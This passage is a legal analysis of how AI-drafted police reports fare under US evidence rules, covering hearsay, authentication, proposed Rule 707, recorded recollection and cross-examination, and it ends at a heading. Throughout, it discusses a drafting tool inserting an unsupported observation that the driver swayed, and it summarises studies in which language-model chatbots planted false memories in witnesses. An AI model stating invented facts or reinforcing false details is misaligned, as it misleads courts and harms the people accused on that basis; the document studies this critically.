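The two groups of cases could leave the driver with nobody to question. If his lawyer objects that the sentence is hearsay, the prosecutor can say that a machine produced it. If the lawyer then objects that the machine is unreliable, the prosecutor can say that the sentence is the officer's own, because he signed it. Nobody can cross-examine the tool, and the officer never perceived the swaying.

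Once the officer adopts the sentence, it is a person's statement and the machine cases no longer apply to it, so the prosecutor cannot use both arguments. Likewise, a label that someone typed on the map would have been hearsay even though a computer displayed it. The defence should ask the judge to make the prosecutor choose one argument. Michael's dissent leads to a similar result, since he attributed the test results to technicians who had reviewed and signed them.

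An officer who adopts a sentence becomes its declarant, but adopting it doesn't give him knowledge of the event. The personal-knowledge rule applies to hearsay declarants as well as live witnesses. According to the official note to Rule 803, the hearsay exceptions do not remove the need for first-hand knowledge. So if the officer adopted the sentence but did not see the driver sway, the judge should exclude it.

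Together, then, the two rules close the gap at trial, unless the officer says that he remembers the swaying.

Authentication is a weaker safeguard than the machine cases suggest. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate a result by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But this is only one example of how to authenticate evidence, and it isn't required for everything that involves a computer. The prosecutor can offer the document as the officer's report and prove that with the officer's signature, without ever showing that the drafting tool is accurate.

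If the prosecutor instead offers the AI draft as machine output, the standard is still low, because the judge needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the process is accurate. Kozinski suggested that a Google Earth programmer, or a witness who frequently works with the program and relies on it, could establish its reliability. An officer who uses Draft One every shift might meet the second description without ever comparing a draft with the footage.

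Judges would also have to decide what "accurate" means for a narrative. A laboratory can calibrate a chromatograph with a sample whose contents it already knows. But a drafting tool could get 99 sentences in 100 right and still be wrong about whether the driver swayed. If the process is supposed to turn the audio into a narrative, and nothing in the audio concerns the driver's balance, the driver's lawyer has a good argument that the process failed for this sentence, however well it usually works.

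In *Goldsmith*, the photographs and video supported one another, and the court treated this as evidence that the camera system was working. A convincing AI draft is not evidence that the language model is reliable, because these models write false sentences as fluently as true ones. The lawyer should raise authentication as a separate objection from hearsay. The defendants in *Washington* and *Lizarraga-Tirado* did not, so neither court had to decide whether the machine was reliable.

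### Andrea Roth's alternatives to cross-examination

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks courts are wrong to stop their analysis once they find that a machine is not a declarant. In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, she argues that a machine's output can mislead a jury for reasons much like those behind the hearsay rule. A program can produce false output because of its design, produce ambiguous output, or analyse data incorrectly. Cross-examination is poorly suited to finding these faults, so she thinks the law should provide other safeguards.

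Roth separates machines that convey a person's assertion from those whose own output a jury has to trust. For the second group, she proposes standards for design and operation, testing before courts rely on the output, and a chance for the opposing side to examine the program before trial. She also suggests requiring disclosure of a machine's earlier outputs on the same subject, as the Jencks Act does for a witness's statements, so that lawyers could use inconsistencies to attack the machine's credibility. In some cases, courts could require testimony from designers or operators. She would extend the Confrontation Clause to some machine evidence because she thinks the accused needs a meaningful way to challenge it even when there is nobody to cross-examine.

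Disclosure of earlier outputs could be especially useful for challenging an AI-drafted statement. Suppose a department had kept its AI drafts from 200 drink-driving stops in which nobody on the recording mentioned the driver's balance. If 60 of those drafts described the driver as unsteady, a judge would have a strong reason to distrust the same claim in the 201st. No officer could provide that information by testifying. The department would have to remove other drivers' personal details, and a department that had left draft retention off would have no drafts to disclose.

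*From Weapons to Events* shows that similar testing is possible. It evaluated four AI systems that analyse police video, using 27 publicly released British recordings. The best system overall reported events that the recording did not support 13.6 per cent of the time, and it attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong speaker. These are not error rates for Draft One, because the systems listed events instead of writing reports, and the recordings included an unusual number of serious incidents. But a department could measure unsupported claims and misattributed speech in AI drafts in much the same way.

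In *Wakefield*, Perlin raised the main commercial objection to disclosing source code. He testified that TrueAllele's code, about 170,000 lines long, was a trade secret. He also said that nobody needed it to judge the system's reliability, because validation studies test the system itself. The court found those studies persuasive. Laboratories had conducted four of the roughly 25 studies independently.

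Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand, because the other evidence was overwhelming, but thought the trial court should not have accepted TrueAllele on such limited information. Perlin had taken part in all the studies in evidence. Rivera wanted the defence and independent experts to have access to the code, and suggested a protective order to restrict what they could do with it. New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes the availability of such an order as an open question. Matthew Hug's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of the code, but the Court has not settled the issue.

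Source code would be less useful for a language model than it was for TrueAllele. Most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and an expert can't read them to find the reason for one sentence. Running the tool on altered recordings would be more informative. For example, an expert could remove the officer's remark about alcohol from the audio and see whether the swaying disappears from the draft. That test would require the vendor to have kept the same version of the model. Perlin said his team had made no effort to preserve earlier versions of TrueAllele.

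Cost is a more serious objection for ordinary cases. An expert's fee could easily exceed the fine for a first drink-driving offence, and few defendants could pay it. A public laboratory could reduce the cost by testing each major version of the software once and publishing the results. But general error rates would not establish whether this driver swayed. Where the footage shows him standing beside the car, it is better evidence than any such test. Roth's safeguards would be more valuable if the driver was off camera and the officer now says he remembers the swaying.

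### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has considered a rule that would adopt some of these safeguards. It started from Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, but a party might avoid it by offering the AI's conclusion through a witness who only ran the software.

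Proposed Rule 707 was meant to prevent this. The first version covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the proposal, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

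Many people objected to the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, they would cover any computer printout. According to Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), some commentators thought a rule was premature, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether to require an expert every time.

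On 7 May 2026, the committee discussed a revised draft, with Roth attending as a guest. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, judges would consider independent testing, the other side's access to the system, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence unless, for example, validation studies show a low rate of error.

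The committee did not send this draft out for another round of comments because it wanted technology experts to examine it first. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the rules committees, also took no action. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

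Even if the rule is adopted, it probably won't apply to the sentence about swaying. The prosecutor would say the evidence is an officer's report, not a product of AI. The defence could answer that the draft note covers AI output presented through a lay witness, and gives the example of a technician who enters a question and prints the answer. An officer who signs a draft without checking it is in a similar position to that technician.

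The requirement that Rule 702 would apply if a human witness made the statement is harder to meet. Anyone who saw the driver sway could testify to it without being an expert, so the sentence wouldn't meet this requirement even if the court treated it as the tool's work. A sentence saying that the driver's eye movements indicated a particular level of alcohol might meet it, because a witness generally needs specialised knowledge to say that. This difference in treatment is odd for AI drafting, since an invented observation can be just as damaging as an invented expert conclusion and is less likely to attract attention.

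The committee's separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), does not fill this gap either. Its definition of generative AI expressly includes text, and the rule would require stronger proof of authenticity once the other side had produced evidence of fabrication. But it targets items that are not what they appear to be. The officer's report is his report, even though one of its sentences is false, so a prosecutor would have a good argument that the draft rule does not apply.

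A judge can use the questions in Rule 707's draft note without waiting for the rule itself. The driver's lawyer can already ask for independent test results and for proof that the department kept the AI draft, and can argue that without them the prosecution has not shown an accurate process under Rule 901(b)(9). The draft note has no legal force, but it shows what a committee of judges and lawyers thought a court would need to know. The lawyer has less legal support for these arguments at a warrant application, before a grand jury or at sentencing, because the federal rules on authentication and expert evidence do not apply there.

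## Offering the report as a record or an aid to memory

A year after the stop, the officer may remember very little of it, so the prosecutor could try to put the final report in front of the jury. If the prosecutor offers it to prove what the driver did, it is hearsay and needs an exception. The exceptions for business records, public records and a witness's old notes all seem to apply at first, but if none does, the officer can still read the report to refresh his memory and then testify.

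### Business records

Companies use Rule 803(6) to prove payments and deliveries from their files. As printed in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the rule covers a record made at or near the time of the event by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied. The organisation must also make such records as a regular practice. An employee who knows the filing system can testify to these facts or sign a certificate. The court excludes the record if the other side shows that its source or how it was made makes it untrustworthy.

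A department that uses Draft One could easily show a regular practice. Its officers write reports on every shift, and the software now produces them by the same steps and in much the same form.

But a record doesn't qualify as a business record just because it is made regularly. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a fatal accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't qualify, even if the railroad took such statements after every accident. Payrolls and bills of lading help to run a railroad, the Court reasoned, but the main use of accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading". If regularity were enough, any company could get its own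 version of an accident into evidence by routinely recording such accidents.

A prosecutor could answer that writing reports is part of policing, whereas taking accident statements is not part of running trains. This argument has some force, since departments use reports to count crimes and plan patrols. But the narrative of a drink-driving arrest is mainly useful to the prosecution, and in *Melendez-Diaz* the Court refused to treat laboratory certificates made for trial as business records. In *United States v. Ware* (1957), the Seventh Circuit had already rejected law-enforcement memoranda offered as business records, partly because prosecutors might otherwise seek a conviction on the memoranda alone after their author had died.

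*Palmer* also quotes Judge Learned Hand's explanation that businesses trust their records partly for the "self-consistency of their contents". A false ledger entry tends to come to light when the books don't balance or a customer disputes a bill, but nothing else in the police file has to agree with the sentence about swaying.

### Informants with no duty to report

Whether the business records rule applies also depends on who supplied the information. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York Court of Appeals case, a motorcyclist died in a collision with a truck, and the defendants offered a policeman's report of the accident. The policeman arrived after the collision and wrote down what people at the scene told him. It was unclear whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what others had said.

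The court held that the trial judge was right to exclude the report. A shop can use its books as evidence without calling every clerk to testify because recording sales is part of each clerk's job, but a bystander has no such duty to the police. New York courts still apply this rule. Under *Memenza v Cole*, information from someone without a business duty to report it needs its own hearsay exception, such as the one for a party's admission.

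The passenger had no duty to report anything, so her remark about the four beers would be excluded even if the rest of the report qualified. The driver's own answers at the car window would be easier to admit because they are a party's statements.

The prosecutor can't name a source for the swaying unless the officer says he saw it. The drafting tool doesn't qualify as the source, because the rule requires "someone with knowledge" and the tool had only the audio.

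The driver's lawyer can also argue that the method of preparation was untrustworthy. After Draft One placed an absent officer at a scene, King County prosecutors warned in a memo quoted by Criminal Legal News that the "consequences will be devastating" if an officer testified to such an error. But one mistake in Washington doesn't show that this report is wrong, and the burden is on the defence. Footage of the driver standing still would be much more persuasive.

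### The bar on police observations

Rule 803(8) admits public records of matters that an official observed while under a legal duty to report them. The officer's report would otherwise fit this description well, but in a criminal case the rule does not cover matters observed by law-enforcement personnel.

Congress added that exclusion deliberately. Representative David Dennis proposed it in 1974 so that defendants could cross-examine their accusers. The Senate then tried to let in reports by officers who were unavailable to testify, but a conference committee removed the Senate's change, which Dennis called "a terrible idea" when he spoke to the House.

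The Second Circuit relied on this history in *United States v. Oates* (1977). Customs officers had found white powder on a man travelling with Paul Oates, and a Customs chemist, Milton Weinberg, had analysed it. When Weinberg fell ill during the trial, prosecutors called another chemist, Shirley Harrington, without asking for a short delay to find out how ill he was. Harrington had never worked with Weinberg or watched him run a test. Prosecutors used her testimony to introduce his report and worksheet, the only evidence that the powder was heroin.

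The court ordered a new trial. It held that the public records exception did not cover the documents, and that prosecutors could not use the business records exception instead. Congress had meant such reports to be "absolutely inadmissible against defendants in criminal cases", and that purpose would fail if a report excluded under one rule could be admitted under another.

Later courts have narrowed *Oates* without abandoning it. The UNC School of Government's *Evidence Rule 803(8) and the Admissibility of Police Reports* lists many courts that refuse to let prosecutors use the business records rule as a "back door" for police reports, including the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Cain* (1980). A Texas court also refused to admit an officer's observations as a *present sense impression*, a description someone gives while perceiving an event or immediately afterwards. That decision could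 matter when officers follow Axon's advice to say aloud what they notice, because a prosecutor might offer a recorded "I smell alcohol" under the same exception.

Some courts do admit a police report as a business record if the officer testifies, because the defence can then question him. The UNC article describes this as hard to reconcile with the text of Rule 803, because none of the rule's exceptions depends on whether the declarant is available. In such a court, the whole report might become an exhibit that the jurors take into deliberations. The driver's lawyer would then need separate objections to the passenger's remark and the mention of swaying.

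The exception admits only what an official observed, so it doesn't cover the sentence about the driver swaying if the model supplied that detail and nobody observed it. AI drafting gives the prosecutor a new argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the swaying wasn't a matter "observed by law-enforcement personnel", but the sentence would still fall outside the exception.

*Oates* could also help a lawyer who has obtained the AI draft. Weinberg's worksheet included a line about who had handled the powder. Someone had crossed out that line on the official report, and nobody could explain who, when or why. The defence's copy of the report was unsigned, although the one offered at trial was signed. The court thought these oddities might justify excluding the report as untrustworthy even under the business records rule, although it didn't decide the case on that ground. An unexplained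 difference between an AI draft and a final report raises much the same doubt, particularly if the department kept no record of edits.

### Routine entries and reports offered by the defence

Some police records fall outside the exclusion. Smith explains in *Hearsay Exceptions* that North Carolina courts admit records of routine, ministerial matters made in a non-adversarial setting, such as booking records. Quimbee's *United States v. Grady* describes a federal prosecution of two men over guns carried to Northern Ireland. The trial court admitted police records from there to show that the guns had been found after the sale.

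In the drink-driving case, this exception might cover the time of booking and the driver's date of birth. The exception depends on what the police recorded and in what setting, and how the driver stood while an officer was deciding whether to arrest him is not routine information. A prosecutor might argue that drafting by software is itself a ministerial task, because software cannot hold a grudge against the driver, but automatic drafting does not change what was recorded or the setting.

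The driver may want to use the report himself, for instance if it records that he answered every question clearly. Read literally, the exclusion would stop him too. According to the evidence treatise chapter *Public Records*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the literal reading because Congress was worried about prosecutors' use of police records and had probably overlooked the effect on defendants.

### Recorded recollection

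Rule 803(5) is the prosecutor's best chance of getting the report's own words to the jury. It applies when a witness once knew about something but can no longer remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in his memory, and the record must accurately reflect what he knew. The prosecutor may then have the record read aloud, but only the defence may offer it as an exhibit.

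According to the drafters' note in the U.S. Code's *Rule 803*, the exception rests on the reliability of a record made while events were fresh. The drafters accepted that a witness's memory loss does not make his notes more accurate. They required memory loss anyway because parties might otherwise rely on statements that lawyers and investigators had carefully prepared for litigation.

Courts disagree about whether the exception covers police reports. The UNC article cites the First and Seventh Circuits among those that allow the reports in, because the officer is in court and the defence can question him. The Ninth Circuit does not, reasoning that reports from the scene of an investigation are less reliable than other public records because officer and suspect are adversaries and the report is likely to be used in litigation.

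Where the exception is available, AI drafting makes it easier to meet the requirement that the officer's memory be fresh, because the tool works quickly and he may sign while he still remembers the stop vividly. But a fresh memory protects against a false sentence only if he compares the sentence with what he remembers.

The requirement that the record reflect the officer's own knowledge is harder to meet. Officers who have forgotten an event often vouch for their notes by saying something like "I don't remember this stop, but I only write down what I see," and courts commonly accept that. An officer who uses a drafting tool can't truthfully say this about sentences he didn't write. He would have to say that he habitually checks each sentence against his memory and deletes whatever he can't confirm, and the officer in the invented case has no such habit.

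The prosecutor would probably point to Draft One's acknowledgement, whose default wording is almost exactly what the rule requires. But the judge should not accept it for the whole report, because it was untrue of some sentences when the officer signed it.

He can vouch for the smell of alcohol, which he noticed himself. The sentence about the beers fails because he never registered the passenger's remark, which would need its own hearsay exception anyway. The sentence about the swaying fails too, unless he saw it and has since forgotten.

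The bloodshot eyes should be the easiest of the four for the officer to vouch for, since he saw them and typed the sentence himself. But by the trial he may no longer remember which sentences he typed. If he can't tell the sentence about the eyes from the one about swaying, he can't honestly vouch for either. A stored AI draft would solve this problem by showing that the sentence about the eyes was not in it. Prosecutors therefore also have a reason to want departments to keep the drafts, although defence lawyers are usually the ones who ask for them.

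### Refreshing the officer's memory

A prosecutor who can't get the report admitted can show it to the officer. The officer says he doesn't recall how the driver was standing, reads the page, and says he now remembers. The American Bar Association explains that the evidence then consists entirely of the witness's testimony in court. The report doesn't have to satisfy the hearsay rule, because nobody is offering it as evidence.

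A prosecutor could refresh an officer's memory with an unedited AI draft that the officer never adopted, because he does not have to have written the document or vouch for it. All that matters legally is whether he remembers the event after reading it, and often only he knows that. If reading the draft has given him a false memory, he will sincerely say that he does.

Judges have some control over this. Michigan Courts' *Refreshing Recollection*, a guide for the state's judges, recommends taking the document away once the witness says his memory has returned. The officer then can't read the report aloud as testimony, but he can still repeat a sentence he has just read. A lawyer who suspects this can ask the judge for permission to question the officer about his memory before the jury hears the answer.

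Rule 612 gives the defence some protection when an officer consults a document while testifying. The defence may see the document, question him about it and put the relevant parts in evidence. If prosecutors refuse to hand it over, the judge must strike his testimony or, if justice requires, declare a mistrial. The federal rule makes an exception for material that the Jencks Act governs.

But officers usually read their reports before they testify, and the federal right is weaker then because the judge orders disclosure only if justice requires it. A House committee chose this approach because it feared "fishing expeditions" through everything a witness had looked at, according to its report in the U.S. Code (2012). *Rule 612 Texas Rules of Evidence* has no such restriction in criminal cases, and gives the opponent the same rights over writings a witness used before testifying as over those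 used while testifying.

The defence will normally have the final report already, so its right under Rule 612 is more useful for obtaining other documents. If the officer prepared by reading the machine transcript or the stored AI draft, the defence can ask for those too. If he read only the final report, the rule gives the defence no right to the AI draft.

### Using the report as an earlier statement

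The report can also be admitted as evidence because of what the officer says on the stand. Until recently, a witness's earlier statement that contradicted their testimony could prove a fact in federal court only if they had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to judge the witness's credibility. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removes the oath requirement from 1 December 2026. The witness must still testify and be open to questioning about the statement.

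Defence lawyers supported the change. According to Furman's 2025 report to the judiciary's rules committee, their national association pointed out that many unsworn inconsistent statements are "contained in police reports". If an officer testifies that the driver could barely speak, but the officer's report says the driver answered clearly, the change would let the defence use the report as proof that the driver spoke clearly.

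The change could also help the prosecution. Suppose the driver was off camera, and the officer honestly testifies that he remembers the driver standing steadily. The prosecutor could offer the report's sentence about swaying as the officer's inconsistent statement and ask the jury to believe the report over the officer who signed it. Colin Miller, a law professor, opposed the amendment because it could allow a conviction based solely on a statement that the witness no longer stands by. If AI drafted the statement, the witness may have signed it without ever really standing by it.

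The police exclusion might not prevent this, because the prosecutor needs no exception for a statement that Rule 801 defines as not hearsay. The driver's lawyer should argue that the officer had no personal knowledge when he signed, and that the sentence can be excluded under Rule 403 because its potential to mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The committee's note explains that the amendment does not make an inconsistent statement sufficient proof by itself. An AI draft that the officer never adopted should fall outside the amended rule, since it is not his statement.

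A report that matches the officer's testimony can also be admitted. If the defense lawyer suggests that the officer recently invented the swaying, or attacks his memory, the prosecutor may be able to respond with the report the officer signed that night. Jurors could easily take the match as confirmation, but it proves very little if the officer learned about the swaying from the report. The defense lawyer should therefore find out what the officer remembers before choosing that line of attack.

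### What reaches the jury

In most courts, the exclusion in Rule 803(8) and the decisions that follow *Oates* will keep the prosecution from handing jurors the report. These rules predate AI drafting and still work when software wrote the text, but they do much less to control the report's content.

| Sentence | Likeliest route to the jury | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Smell of alcohol | The officer's testimony, or a reading under Rule 803(5) | Few, if he noticed the smell |
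| Four beers | The passenger's testimony, or the recording if her remark fits a hearsay exception | The officer can't vouch for what she said or what the driver drank |
| Swaying | The officer's testimony after the report "refreshes" his memory | He has no personal knowledge, but may believe that he has |
| Bloodshot eyes | The officer's testimony, or a reading under Rule 803(5) | If he has forgotten the stop, he may need the AI draft to show that he typed it |

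The invented sentence is most likely to get into evidence through refreshed testimony, the route with the fewest checks. To have the sentence read aloud as a record, the prosecutor would have to show that the officer once knew it was true, but refreshed testimony requires only that he say he remembers now. The driver's lawyer should ask the judge to have the officer, before he sees the report in court, say everything he remembers about how the driver stood.

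## Cross-examining the officer and calling other witnesses

If the officer testifies about the swaying, the driver's lawyer can then question him about it under oath. The Confrontation Clause guarantees that opportunity, but not that the officer will be able to explain anything.

### Witnesses who can't explain themselves

In *Delaware v. Fensterer* (1985), prosecutors said that William Fensterer had strangled his fiancée with a cat leash. An FBI agent, Allen Robillard, testified that one of the hairs on the leash had been pulled out by force. He knew three methods for determining this, but even after reading his notes he couldn't say which one he had used. Delaware's supreme court thought this made cross-examination "an exercise in futility" and overturned the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Confrontation Clause does not guarantee witnesses free of "forgetfulness,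 confusion, or evasion", only a full and fair chance to expose those faults. The jury had heard that Robillard couldn't explain his opinion.

Robillard gave that opinion live in court. The statement in *United States v. Owens* (1988) is closer to a police report because it was made before trial. John Foster worked at a federal prison in California, where an attacker fractured his skull with a metal pipe. About three weeks later, Foster told an FBI agent that James Owens had attacked him and picked out Owens's photograph. At trial, Foster remembered making the identification but not seeing his attacker. He couldn't say whether any of his hospital visitors had suggested Owens's name, and one hospital record indicated that he had blamed someone else.

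The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of the identification, holding that the Clause guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, whether or not the questioning succeeds. Owens's lawyer could still attack Foster's memory and argue that a visitor had planted the name, and did so in closing argument. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this "a hollow formalism". In his view, the real accuser was Foster as he was in May 1982, whom nobody could question any more.

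Under *Owens*, an officer who takes the oath and answers willingly will normally satisfy the Clause, even if he answers every question about the swaying with "I don't know." The Court in *Fensterer* left open whether memory loss could ever be severe enough to violate the Clause, but it is hard to imagine a much worse case than Foster's in *Owens*.

### Forgetting and never having known

When asked about the swaying, the officer might say "I don't remember" or "the software wrote that and I approved it". A court would probably treat the two answers alike under the Confrontation Clause, but they are very different as evidence.

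A jury can reasonably believe an observation that the witness has since forgotten. Foster's memory had gone by 1983, but Brennan pointed out that this cast no doubt on what Foster had remembered in May 1982. Jurors could likewise conclude that the officer saw the driver sway, recorded it that night and has since forgotten. But if he says the software wrote the sentence, and admits that he had no memory of any swaying when he approved it, they have no reason to think he ever knew the driver swayed. That admission would be "self-impeaching", as Brennan said of Robillard's forgetfulness.

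The franker answer therefore weakens the driver's constitutional objection, because it shows that the questioning worked. His lawyer should then ask the judge to strike the sentence for lack of personal knowledge. The lawyer should also argue that *Owens* does not cover an officer who never had a basis for his belief. A trial judge would probably reject that argument, but raising it allows an appeal court to consider it.

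The worrying answer is "I don't remember this stop, but I wouldn't have signed the report if it weren't true." It sounds like ordinary forgetting, and the officer may believe it. The lawyer has to find out whether the officer ever saw the driver sway.

### Six questions about the report

The safest place to ask is a hearing without a jury, where a bad answer does little harm. The lawyer could ask:

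1. Without looking at your report, how did the driver stand beside the car?
2. When did you first read the AI draft, and had you written anything down before that?
3. Which sentences did you add, remove or change?
4. How long did you spend on the draft before you signed?
5. Did you watch the footage before you signed, and have you watched it since?
6. Where did the sentence about the driver swaying come from?

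The lawyer has to ask the first question before anything reminds the officer of the report's wording. The lawyer then asks the next four so that the officer commits to an account of his review before seeing the records.

Suppose the department kept the AI draft and the logs. The officer says he doesn't remember how the driver stood, that he reviewed the draft carefully and that he changed "a few things". Comparing the draft with the final report shows one change, the added sentence about bloodshot eyes. The logs show he signed seven minutes after requesting the draft, without opening the 25-minute recording. The lawyer then shows him that the sentence about swaying is the same in both versions. The officer agrees that nobody on the audio mentions the driver's balance. Finally, the lawyer plays the footage of the driver standing still.

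In front of a jury, the lawyer should stop there. Asking why the officer left the sentence in invites him to say "because I saw it". At a pre-trial hearing, the lawyer should ask why, because the answer will largely decide the objection about personal knowledge. An unsigned AI draft probably isn't the officer's statement, but that doesn't matter here because the lawyer is using it only to prove what was on the officer's screen.

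Criminal Legal News reports further questions that Ferguson suggests, such as which discrepancies the officer found and where his notes of them are. It also mentions that Axon asks officers to flag "False Statements" in drafts as part of its quality survey. The lawyer can ask whether this officer has ever flagged one. If he has, he knew the tool invents things. If he has never found one in hundreds of reports, he may not have been looking.

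The comparison also helps the prosecutor, because an officer who added a sentence about bloodshot eyes evidently read closely enough to notice that something was missing. The defense lawyer can reply that the same officer overlooked an invented sentence, but some jurors will still think he was careful.

### The same questions without the AI draft

If the draft no longer exists, the lawyer has nothing to contradict the officer's answers about what he changed. Telling him that the software wrote a sentence would be a mistake, because he could say that he typed it himself and nobody could prove otherwise.

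The lawyer can still use the audio to question the officer. Nobody on it mentions the driver's balance, so either the software made up the sentence about it or the officer added it from a memory he now says he doesn't have. The lawyer can ask him which it was, and if he can't say, he has conceded that he doesn't know where that part of his evidence came from.

He may also get the answer wrong in good faith. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. They did some of this alone and some with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the idea had come from AI and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95 per cent lower than for work done entirely alone. When the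 person had come up with the idea and AI had written the sentence, the odds were 86 per cent lower.

A 95 per cent cut in the odds of being right is a smaller cut in accuracy. Someone who would otherwise be right 95 times in 100 would still be right about half the time. The participants also overestimated how well they had done. An AI-assisted police report mixes human and AI work in the same way, and the officer has to remember it after a year and perhaps dozens of similar stops. But unlike the participants, an officer who did see a driver sway may remember the event itself and not only who wrote the sentence.

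### When the officer says he remembers

The hardest answer for the defence to challenge is "Yes, I remember him swaying", particularly if the driver was off camera. The officer may be right, or his memory may come from the AI draft. Defence counsel can ask when he first read the draft and how often he has reread the report. His answers can make the second explanation plausible, but they can't prove it.

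Several experiments have tested whether AI can create such memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group answered on a form, the second answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. A control group answered no misleading questions.

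| How participants met the false details | False memories straight after | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The language model group's error rate was at first more than three times the control group's, but after a week it was less than twice as high, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The chatbot also praised participants for agreeing with it, which a drafting tool doesn't do, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of reading a draft.

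*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. In its experiment, 180 people were given a news article, and some then read an AI summary of it that contained false details. According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories. But according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the increase was too small to rule out chance. Only discussing the article with a misleading chatbot had a clear effect. With 36 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reading the misleading summary. The larger experiment by Spearing and colleagues did find harm from reading a false AI-generated police report, although its participants had not witnessed the incident.

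In *Tell Me What I Missed* (2026), Zhou, Gong and colleagues had 28 participants watch a 36-second video of a robbery, wait 15 minutes and write a witness statement with GPT. Some used an ordinary version of GPT, and others used one that followed a standard eyewitness protocol. A witness statement is meant to record what the witness saw, but some people in the ordinary group asked GPT for details they might have missed. In that group, people who felt they had understood the event clearly were also more likely to trust what GPT wrote. The protocol group judged their own memory more accurately. Everyone used AI, so the experiment can't show whether using it made memory worse.

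Researchers have tested police officers much less. *Law and (rec)order*, a paper on body cameras and memory, cites a study in which 11 officers wrote statements after a use-of-force exercise, watched footage from cameras in their eyewear and then amended their statements. They corrected only some of their errors. Researchers have since run other simulations with officers and cameras, but no published experiment seems to have tested officers' memory of a real or staged incident after they read an AI draft about it.

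Watching the footage can change an account too. The University of Sydney (2020) described an experiment in which 97 students wore chest cameras while they viewed a simulated theft in virtual reality. One participant's first statement included a drug deal, which the participant removed after watching the footage. The fifth question is therefore whether the officer has watched the video since he signed. If he has, his testimony may match the video because he learned the details from it.

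The footage may not fully correct the jury's impression either. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) found that the more people identified with the police, the more their recall matched an officer's report. According to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, a falsified report misled volunteers even though the video did not support it. A lawyer who plays the clip of the driver standing still should tell jurors what to look for, because they may not notice that it conflicts with the officer's report.

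### Reports without rough edges

Lawyers look for hedges and small contradictions in a report. An officer writing alone might put that a driver "seemed a bit unsteady", or describe smelling alcohol before the driver had opened the window, and either gives the lawyer something to question the officer about. A model that turns a messy recording into a clear narrative may remove both. Criminal Legal News reports that drafting systems replace some words with "more objective" ones, so the words people used at the scene may never appear in the official record. If a passenger said "about four, I think" and the report records "four beers", it leaves out her uncertainty.

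Disagreements between officers may disappear as well. Two officers who write separately will usually differ on something, and the differences help to show what each noticed. If both use drafts made from recordings of the same conversation, their reports can contain the same mistake. Stanley argued in 2024 that when a report merely reworks the recording, a court is left with one piece of evidence and a summary of it.

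Losing the officer's hesitant wording matters less if the recording survives, because it contains every hesitation. Defence lawyers twenty years ago usually had no such recording, and the stock phrases in officers' own reports were never very tentative. The problem is worse for things the camera missed, such as the smell of alcohol, because the report may be the only early account of how sure the officer was.

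### Calling the sergeant

Even a completely honest officer can't explain why the model wrote that the driver swayed. The defence may want to call someone else.

The supervisor who approved the report is the easiest witness to get. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to compulsory process, under which the court orders witnesses to attend, and a local sergeant has little ground for resisting a subpoena. He can say whether he watched the footage, how long he spent on the report and how often he sends reports back. He may not have known that AI was involved, since experienced supervisors in the study by Adams and colleagues couldn't tell.

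He can't say whether the driver swayed. He might also tell the jury that this officer is one of his most careful, which could hurt the defence. His evidence is more useful at a pre-trial hearing, where the lawyer can use it to show that the department's second check consisted only of reading the text.

### Calling someone from Axon

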